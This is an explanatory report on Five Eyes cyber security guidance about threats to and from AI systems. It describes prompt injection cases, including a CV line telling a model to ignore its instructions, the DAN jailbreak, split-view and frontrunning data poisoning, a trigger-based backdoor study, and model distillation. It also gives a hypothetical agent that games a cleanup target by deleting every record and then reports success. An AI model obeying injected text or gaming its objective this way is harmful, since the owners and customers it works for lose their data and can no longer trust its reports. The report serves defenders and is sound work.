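# How the Five Eyes frames threats to AI systems and threats from AI

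## The joint publications and the three places a threat can come from

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five countries' cyber security agencies also publish advice together for anyone who runs computer systems, and since November 2023 some of that advice has been about artificial intelligence. A text counts as a joint publication when agencies from several of the five countries issue it together, with or without agencies from elsewhere.

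### The agencies and what they publish

Six agencies usually sign the joint publications. Four are national cyber security centres, each part of its country's signals intelligence service: the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) in the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in the Communications Security Establishment, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) in the Government Communications Security Bureau, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) in GCHQ. The other two are American: the National Security Agency (NSA), which is also a signals intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The FBI often joins as a seventh. Most of these organisations exist to watch hostile states and criminals, so they could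 be expected to look first for an adversary when they turned to AI.

The agencies issue the joint publications as advisers, not regulators. In *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, the journalist Martin (2026) quotes the Australian Signals Directorate's assurance to hacked organisations that it "is not a regulator". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) calls itself the government's "technical and operational authority", a claim to expertise rather than the power to impose fines. CISA can issue directives that bind US federal civilian agencies, but the joint publications are not binding. In them, the agencies "recommend" and "urge", and they offered the first one "as is", disclaiming liability for any loss from using it. In January 2024 they told organisations that few regulations existed to make AI systems secure, and that each organisation would have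 to weigh a system's risks for itself.

The table lists the main joint publications on AI. "All six" means the six agencies just named.

| Date | Publication | Authoring agencies | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | All six, the FBI and agencies of 13 other countries | Providers of AI systems |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with artificial intelligence* | All six, the FBI, CERT NZ and agencies of Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden | Organisations that use AI systems |
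| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | All six and the FBI | Organisations that run AI systems which others developed |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | The FBI and five of the six (no Canadian agency) | Organisations that build or run AI systems |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* | All six, the FBI and agencies of Germany and the Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
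| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | All six | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents |
| June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | The heads of all six | Boards and executives |
| August 2026 | *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand centres (no US agency) | Organisations' cyber security teams |

"Five Eyes guidance" is a loose name for this collection. Only three of the eight publications come from agencies of all five countries and nobody else: the April 2024 text, whose authoring agencies CISA lists in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the May 2026 guidance on agents, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). NCSC-UK and CISA led the 2023 guidelines, but the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists co-authors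 from 13 countries outside the alliance, including Chile, Nigeria, Poland and South Korea. It also lists several AI developers as contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Two of the publications have no author from one of the alliance's members. CyberExperts' *Global Powers Unite to Fortify AI Models Against Cyber Threats*, a news report, not an official page, lists American, Australian, British and New Zealand authors for *AI Data Security*, but no Canadian ones. The August 2026 guidance has no American author, as NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) and the Canadian announcement confirm. Neither agency gave a reason. Another text, on AI supply chains, has the NSA among its authors but not CISA, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* adds Japanese,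 South Korean and Singaporean partners.

The texts are written for different readers, so they cover different things. In 2023 the agencies addressed "providers", meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. In January 2024 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote for customers, explaining that *Engaging with artificial intelligence* was about using AI systems securely and not about building secure ones. The April 2024 guidance is for organisations that run a system someone else built, either on their own premises or in a private cloud. NCSC-NZ (2024) warned that it did not apply to organisations that merely use an AI system others have deployed, so a firm that rents a chatbot from a vendor is covered by the January text instead. The December 2025 principles concern operational technology, the equipment that controls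 physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks.

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning. The 2023 guidelines define it as software built around models, which are components that pick up patterns in data without a person writing out the rules. The guidelines cover all machine learning, "not just frontier models" (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), as CISA put it when it released the text. The agencies tell providers to test a system's security before releasing it, and also to test for things like safety and fairness, which they call "out of scope for these guidelines".

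### "Both to and from AI systems"

The five countries' ministers for home affairs, security and immigration meet in the Five Country Ministerial, a forum separate from the cyber security agencies. Its communiqués contain no technical advice, but the 2024 one covers threats to AI and threats from AI in a single phrase. In it, the ministers warned that the rapid development and deployment of AI could create new security vulnerabilities, "including both to and from AI systems" (Five Country Ministerial, 2024).

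Read strictly, the ministers' sentence leaves room for an AI system that does damage by itself, because it separates vulnerabilities "from AI systems" from the risk that AI will give "malign actors" a platform for doing harm faster and on a larger scale. That reading may put too much weight on a parenthesis. The ministers went straight on to name what worried them most, and every item involves a person behind the harm: disinformation, malware, terrorist and violent extremist content, non-consensual deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material.

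Later communiqués did not repeat the phrase. In the next one, the Five Country Ministerial (2025) treated AI as a tool that terrorists and sexual abusers exploit and that governments can use against them. A year later, the Five Country Ministerial (2026) wrote of AI's risks to national security "when used by malicious actors", which is narrower than the 2024 wording. The ministers also reported discussing which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny, without naming any. Skill at hacking and a tendency to evade human control would be obvious candidates, but the communiqué does not make clear whether the ministers had either in mind.

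The agencies used the same pair of prepositions in January 2024, when they advised organisations to plan for incidents "arising from, or to" their AI systems. Again, they did not separate the ways in which an incident can arise from a system. The wording became more exact in May 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) covers threats to agentic systems and vulnerabilities within them, "as well as risks arising from agentic AI behaviour".

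The phrase "from AI" covers two different kinds of threat. A person can use an AI system against a victim, or the system can cause harm that nobody intended. With attacks on AI systems included, there are three places a threat can come from.

In an **attack on an AI system**, someone harms, manipulates or steals the system or its data. The agencies usually call the attacker a malicious actor, which can be any individual, group or state that intends harm. Some attacks are ordinary hacking aimed at an AI system. Others, which specialists call adversarial machine learning, exploit the way a model learns or responds. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. Model theft means copying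 a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or training an imitation on its answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had warned about Chinese companies using the imitation method. That warning came only from US agencies and is not a joint publication.

In an **AI-enabled attack**, a person uses AI to harm someone else, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws faster. The victim need not own any AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), another purely American document, describes attackers who automate stages of a break-in with tools built on language models.

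**Harm from an AI system's own behaviour.** An AI system can do damage that no attacker caused and its operator did not intend. The cause may be a plain mistake. *Engaging with artificial intelligence* gives the example of a New York lawyer who in 2023 copied court cases invented by ChatGPT into a legal brief. The cause may also be misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. One form of misalignment is specification gaming, in which the system meets the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. The most extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. These problems matter more with AI agents, which are systems built on a model that plan and take actions through tools with little human intervention, because an agent can take a wrong action as well as write a wrong sentence.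 The Australian Cyber Security Centre has addressed the subject on its own, in an alert titled *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

### One loss, three causes

A hypothetical online retailer has 200,000 customer records in a database. It uses an AI agent to read customers' emails and keep their records correct, so the agent can edit and delete entries. On Monday morning, the retailer finds the database empty.

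Perhaps somebody manipulated the agent with an email sent over the weekend. The email contained an instruction to purge all the records, written in white text on a white background, and the agent obeyed. This is prompt injection, an attack on an AI system. The attacker shares the blame with whoever built and installed an agent that a stranger's email could command. The agencies' 2023 guidelines place much of that responsibility on the provider, because users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of a system they bought. The retailer or its supplier can add protections outside the model by screening incoming text and restricting what the agent can do. The guidelines recommend such restrictions for any AI component that changes files or sends output to other systems.

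Alternatively, a criminal may have used an AI tool to find an unpatched flaw in the retailer's web shop, got in through it and deleted everything. This would be an AI-enabled attack. The agent would have had no part in it, so screening the agent's emails would not have helped. The blame would fall on the criminal, and partly on the retailer if the patch had been available for weeks. The company whose model the criminal used might also share the blame if its safeguards were poor. The remedies are the familiar ones that the agency heads urged on executives in June 2026, such as patching faster and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

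In the last possibility, the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, in this case specification gaming, and no criminal is involved. On Friday a manager told the agent to reduce the number of faulty records to zero by Monday. Some 3,000 customers had no valid address on file, and writing to each of them would have taken weeks. The agent instead deleted every record in the database, which left no faulty ones, and accurately reported that it had met its target. Nobody meant to harm the retailer, so the fault is more like carelessness. The manager was careless in setting the target, the retailer in allowing mass deletion without review, and perhaps the developer too, if the model is prone to shortcuts that any new employee would know to avoid. Patches and email filters would not have helped, because there was no flaw to exploit and no hidden instruction to catch. The retailer needs a better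 target, trials that look for such shortcuts before the agent touches live data, and a person who approves anything irreversible. If the model itself is inclined to take such shortcuts, only further training by the developer is likely to remove that inclination.

Some precautions help whatever the cause. A backup that neither the agent nor the intruder can reach would restore the records in all three versions of the story. Taking away the agent's power to delete would have prevented the deletions caused by the hidden email and by the overzealous clean-up, because the restriction works regardless of why the agent issues a command. Security agencies can therefore give useful advice about a misbehaving agent without any theory of misalignment. This advice has limits, because an agent that can edit but not delete could still bring the count of faulty records to zero by filling in 3,000 invented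 addresses.

The cases are also hard to tell apart afterwards. The database log shows a valid command from the agent's own account whether an outsider's email or the manager's target prompted the deletion. The difference is in what the agent read beforehand. The 2023 guidelines advise providers to log a system's inputs so that they can investigate "compromise or misuse". Both terms imply a culprit, and a retailer that plans only for culprits may spend a long time searching its inbox for a malicious email that doesn't exist.

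## Attacks on AI systems: manipulation, poisoned data and stolen models

The agencies wrote about attacks on AI systems first and have covered them in the most detail. Their 2023 guidelines are mostly about such attacks, and a later joint text even quotes the cost of corrupting a dataset. The guidelines' main concept is adversarial machine learning, which the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre defines as exploiting "fundamental vulnerabilities" in machine learning components, including software, hardware, workflows and supply chains. The agencies list three effects an attacker can achieve: making a model classify or predict badly, letting users perform unauthorised actions, and extracting sensitive information about the model.

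All three effects require an attacker. The agencies knew of more dangers than they covered. They left safety and fairness tests out of scope, but their reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

### Inputs that mislead a model

The simplest attack leaves the model alone and changes what goes into it. Suppose that a model f sorts inputs into classes, so that f(x) is its verdict on an input x. The attacker looks for a small change δ that alters the verdict:

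f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can make, for instance because people would notice a larger one. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes affect its output most. Without a copy, the attacker can try many changes and observe the outputs.

In *Engaging with artificial intelligence*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a music-sharing service that checks uploads for copyright. A user slightly speeds up a protected song, and the check passes it although listeners still recognise it. The change is small to a listener but large in the audio file, where it alters nearly every number, so a defender who prepares only for faint added noise would probably miss it.

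Prompt injection manipulates a language model through the text it reads. The agencies' case study from January 2024 is "Do Anything Now", a persona that users persuaded ChatGPT to adopt so that it would ignore its safety rules. OpenAI tried to stop this, but users got round the fixes with new versions of the prompt. Those users typed the prompts themselves, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker may have no access to the system and only needs to leave text where the model will read it.

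In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by NCSC-UK in December 2025, David C describes how prompt injection could work in recruitment. A developer writes an instruction asking the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. The software pastes each candidate's CV into the same prompt, below the instruction. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

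In April 2024 the agencies recommended validating and sanitising all input to reduce the risk of such attacks. This is a familiar defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C, NCSC-UK's technical director for platforms research, argues that treating the two attacks as alike is dangerous. A database can keep commands and data apart, so a well-written website never runs a visitor's text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train it to prioritise their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make the attack harder. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He also warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

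His alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority for them. He says developers should assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input can use all of the model's tools, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. He likes a rule from an online discussion under which a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. A model reading a stranger's email would then lose access to tools the stranger shouldn't use. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

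This is one official's argument on one agency's blog, and he says only that it is likely. Models might become hard enough to fool that many organisations could accept the remaining risk. But an attacker can keep trying until something works, so a low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents. The joint guidance has moved some way towards his view. In May 2026, NCSC-NZ and the other agencies still recommended prompt injection filters, but they wrote that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

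### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The fullest joint treatment is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which covers three risk areas: the data supply chain, meaning data that an organisation takes from others; maliciously modified data; and data drift, where the data a system receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. Its section on supply chains explains how an outsider could poison a model without breaking into anything.

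In split-view poisoning, the attacker exploits the fact that some large datasets are lists of web addresses. The curators look at the content when they compile the list, but some of the domains later expire. The attacker buys them and puts up different content, which everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker exploits the fact that Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. A malicious edit made just before the copy can get into it before a volunteer removes the edit. The agencies report that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies drew on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes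 both attacks and proposes low-overhead defences.

To counter split-view poisoning, curators should publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that no longer matches if the item changes. Downloaders should then discard any item that fails the check. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. Neither defence works for data crawled directly from the web, because nobody ever checked an original version. For such data, the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use it for now.

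An organisation that buys a finished model has to rely on the developer to check the training data. The NSA and its partners want developers to certify that their training data contained no "known compromised data". Such a certificate is useful, but a developer who failed to detect poisoned data could still sign it in good faith.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish when the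 trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally.

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, because they also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran each combination three times. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues say that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would taint about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share those 250 documents made up.

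This result undercuts the joint advice in *AI Data Security* to add clean data during training, which is meant to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, if they are few. By any ordinary standard 250 documents are few, yet a larger amount of clean data didn't weaken their effect. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

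Another of their experiments does give some support to the idea of forgetting. When they trained a poisoned model for a long time on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. So clean data may help more when it follows the poisoned data than when it is mixed in with it. The agencies published their advice five months before the study came out, so they could not have taken it into account. They still listed *AI Data Security* as further reading in May 2026.

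Backdoors can also go undetected under the agencies' rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift. The NSA and its partners write that slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise it. A model with a backdoor may show neither kind of change. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. An operator monitoring such a model would see nothing unusual until the attacker used the trigger.

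It is less clear how far the study applies to commercial models. Its largest model is small compared with frontier models, and it taught models to produce gibberish, a crude behaviour that a developer's filters might well catch. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), another study of backdoors, cites experiments in which malicious behaviour survived this stage when between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Even the lower figure is about 60 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model, so those experiments don't show whether a backdoor created with 250 documents would survive. They also concerned what chatbots write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that making a deployed agent take a harmful action is a separate problem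 for the attacker.

### Copied weights and imitations

The 2023 guidelines distinguish between stealing a model directly, by accessing its weights, and indirectly, by querying it. They recommend standard cyber security against direct theft and controls on queries against indirect theft.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA published jointly with other agencies, has the most specific advice on weights. It calls them "the essence of the AI system" because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. It advises organisations that run a model on their own machines to encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them. The weights should be stored in a vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network, and two people should have to act together before anyone gets access. The paper also recommends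 switching off unneeded hardware connections and guarding against side channels, which are leaks through things like a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Interfaces should return only the data that a task requires.

Of these measures, only the last hinders an imitator, who doesn't need access to the weights. The imitator sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model on them. *Engaging with artificial intelligence* gives the example of an insurer whose model produces quotes for customers. A competitor could request enough quotes to build a replica and avoid the cost of developing a model. The NSA and its partners advise operators to monitor for attempts to collect a model's responses in bulk. This is harder than protecting stored weights, because each question may look like an ordinary customer's.

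The NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September with CISA and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to the three agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over many providers, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round restrictions on access from China. MiniMax also allegedly used prompt injection to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

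Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) had already reported a similar White House warning in April, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had made such claims earlier that year. The advisory is far more detailed, though its dates for DeepSeek don't quite fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in August and September of that year. DeepSeek's later updates to its models might explain the mismatch, and the mismatch doesn't show that the wider accusation is wrong.

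The advisory mentions "allied nations" only as partners in a coordinated response. None of their agencies signed it, probably in part because the companies it describes as victims are all American. The joint texts treat imitation as an intellectual property matter between businesses, whereas the US agencies describe a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to how the Chinese companies got access, in breach of the developers' terms of use, and to what the companies took.

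One remedy for distillation is hard to reconcile with the earlier joint guidance. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers who suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the answers are less useful as training data. Developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would then get worse answers without being told. In 2023 the same three agencies and their allies urged providers to embrace "radical transparency" and build systems that "function as intended".

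### When the target is an agent

AI agents are vulnerable to all of these attacks, and a compromised agent can do more damage than other AI systems. In May 2026, NCSC-NZ and its partners warned that malicious instructions in a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware.

An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, which nobody considered much of a risk. Through it, the attacker gains the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarm, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action comes from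 a trusted account.

The agencies call this a confused deputy, the idea David C had applied to language models five months earlier. A conventional program with the same excessive permissions would also be dangerous, but it would accept only the commands its programmers had provided for. An agent acts on requests in ordinary language, so an attacker has many more ways to phrase one. The agencies recommend giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs, checking them at each request, issuing credentials that expire when the job is done, and requiring a person's approval for actions with serious consequences. They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Approving payments does not fit that description, so an organisation that followed their advice would not have deployed this agent.

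### Systems that work until someone interferes

Nearly all these defences treat the AI system as an asset that works as intended unless someone interferes with it. Encryption, hashes and access controls keep a model as its developer made it, but they can't correct a fault that was there from the start. A matching hash shows that an organisation received the model its supplier shipped, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves well.

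But some of the risks the agencies describe don't require an attacker. One is data drift, which causes a decline that the NSA and its partners call "natural and expected". For example, a supplier might switch from miles to kilometres, or a merger might change which files employees open, so that a security system mistakes their normal work for an intrusion. Even in the part of *AI Data Security* about maliciously modified data, three of the five risks can arise without malice: missing descriptions of the data, statistical bias and accidental duplicates.

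Hallucination, where a model produces plausible falsehoods, fits even less well because it doesn't require an attacker. The agencies still included it among common AI-related threats in January 2024, next to data poisoning and model theft. In May 2026 they attributed it to training, explaining that developers typically train language models to produce text like the material that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question goes beyond what the models know. An organisation could therefore protect its data, prompts and weights perfectly and still get invented answers. The agencies also warn that when several agents work together, one agent can take another's invented output as input.

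## AI as a tool for attackers

An AI system can be secure and work as its developer intended, yet still be dangerous because of the person using it. The main joint publication on this threat is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page document. The heads of all six agencies signed it on 22 June 2026 and addressed it to boards and executives, whose companies may never have bought an AI system.

### A forecast of "months"

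The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", so people with less skill can mount attacks. They say it also makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

The effect of that shorter time is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a software maker releases a patch, which also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw is. If attackers need e days to build a working exploit and a company needs p days to install the patch, the company is exposed for

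max(0, p − e) days

If the hypothetical online retailer installs patches 30 days after they are released, attackers who need 21 days to build an exploit have nine days to break in. If AI cuts their work to one day, they have 29 days. To reduce that to nine again, the retailer would have to patch within ten days.

The forecast is much vaguer. The agency heads write that frontier models are "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They give no probability or measure of transformation, and they name no model or country. Some of the press coverage was more specific than the statement. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) puts such attacks in the future, but the agency heads wrote that adversaries were already using AI. The Decoder's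 *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* repeats a claim from the Guardian, which isn't in the statement, that models capable of taking down governments were months away.

The statement came ten days after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already worried the agencies. NCSC-NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relayed Anthropic's account that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) and turn them into working exploits.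 Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models also helped explain the urgency.

The agency heads wrote nothing about AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The same six agencies had covered the subject a month earlier in their guidance on AI agents, so they can hardly have overlooked it. They may have wanted a short statement for executives to make only one point.

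### Familiar advice

The statement asks companies to take five actions: make fewer systems reachable from outside, patch faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, tighten control over who can access what, and rehearse for incidents. The agency heads admit that these measures "are not new".

The measures fit the causal claim. Faster patching reduces p directly. An unsupported system gets no patches, so it stays exposed. Patching can't help against a zero-day vulnerability, but the other measures can. An attacker has more trouble reaching a system that isn't on the internet, an intruder with narrow permissions can do less, and a company that has practised its recovery will probably lose less when somebody gets in.

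Still, reporters noticed the gap between the warning and the advice. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and mostly a restatement of core advice. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive observed that experts had been recommending the same things for decades. If so, many companies have ignored that advice, and it isn't obvious why another three-page statement would change that. The statement contains no deadlines. According to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*, CISA had recently gone further with US federal agencies, requiring them to sort vulnerabilities by priority and decide which ones they must patch in less than three days.

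The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* describes the familiarity of the remedies as "in a sense, the point". On this view, AI mostly helps attackers exploit weaknesses that companies already have, so the old remedies still work and have become more urgent. Whether that is right depends on how attackers use AI. National agencies, rather than the alliance as a whole, provided some evidence the following autumn.

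### The attacks of autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of NCSC-UK and one of the six signatories, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which covered the speech, noted that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws vendors were finding.

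Three weeks later, NCSC-UK's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is slightly at odds with the earlier reports. The agency may have taken some weeks to recognise the pattern, or attackers may have been using AI more often without exploiting many more flaws in total.

The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, the automated break-in tools that CISA has also described. Their makers designed them for security teams to test their own organisation's defences by attacking it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes NCSC-UK as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell on access to commercial models. Compared with a human attacker, a framework works faster, searches exhaustively and costs little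 to run. But NCSC-UK found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and concluded that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The FBI published its own warning on 5 December, reporting that malicious actors had been running "SI-enabled campaigns" since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that a Trump administration order directs agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI was describing people using AI tools, though a foreign reader could easily take the term to mean machines that have escaped human control. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the notice, the attackers' AI frameworks handle each stage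 of an attack, from scouting a network to stealing its data, while a person chooses the victims and oversees the process.

The June forecast was fairly accurate on timing. AI-assisted attacks began to rise about three months after it, and the models kept improving. On 1 December, NCSC-UK's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency did so because two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the institute had planted no flaw for them to find.

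It is harder to judge whether AI has "fundamentally" transformed attacks, as the agency heads predicted. NCSC-UK gave no figure for the marked rise it reported and the FBI gave no count of incidents, so the increase could be modest or enormous. Companies that had read the June warning may also have looked harder for signs of AI. NCSC-UK's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but probably won't change their goals. The claim that AI lets less skilled people attack has the least support. It is plausible, since the frameworks are cheap and automatic, but the FBI had found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, the best-known framework, and the state-sponsored groups were already capable hackers.

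The British evidence supports the reply to the critics, with one reservation. NCSC-UK can only judge the attacks it has seen, and it describes the current frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect. A stealthier attack might be both harder to prevent and missing from its sample, and the agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Its examples also suggest that faster patching is not always what a company needs most. One example is a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. Patching doesn't fix this, because someone has to know the key exists and revoke it.

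### AI as the defence

The agency heads also recommend AI as part of the defence. They write that adversaries are using it to move faster and that defenders "must do the same." They expect companies that build AI into their security work to find flaws earlier, notice unusual behaviour and respond more quickly.

Three months later, Dave Chismon, NCSC-UK's chief technology officer for architecture, was much more cautious. He wrote in a blog post that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Attacks suit automation, he argues, because an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives the attacker's tool a clear signal of success. Defence often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender acts on live systems that the company needs. An AI agent that installs a bad patch can take down the network connection that staff use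 to work from home, and a mistaken firewall rule can stop a business function. Chismon would start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and he judges other uses partly by how easily someone can reverse the result.

If a defensive action of this kind went wrong, the AI system's own behaviour would cause the harm. The June statement urges executives to put AI into their security operations but does not warn them about this risk. The concern soon became more than theoretical when models from four developers reached real systems during security tests that summer.

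In December, the FBI advised organisations to contain attacks automatically but to have a person sign off payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This division is sensible if containment means something like disconnecting a laptop, which an administrator can undo in a minute. It would be riskier if an AI system could disconnect a hospital's servers.

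### Who has to act against misuse

The agencies give providers much of the responsibility for protecting AI systems from attack, because users can seldom judge the risks of a system they bought. The victim of an AI-enabled attack is in a worse position. A retailer attacked this way, for example, has no contract with the developer whose model the criminal used, and may never learn which model it was. By the agencies' own reasoning, developers should also take on much of the responsibility for preventing AI-enabled attacks.

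In the June statement, the agency heads ask very little of AI developers. They want "secure-by-design" to become standard practice, but that principle is about building products with fewer flaws and applies to software makers in general. In a closing line, they call on industry leaders, "including vendors", to act now and work together. They don't ask developers to measure a model's hacking ability before release, train it to refuse help with attacks, check who their customers are or close the accounts of those who abuse it.

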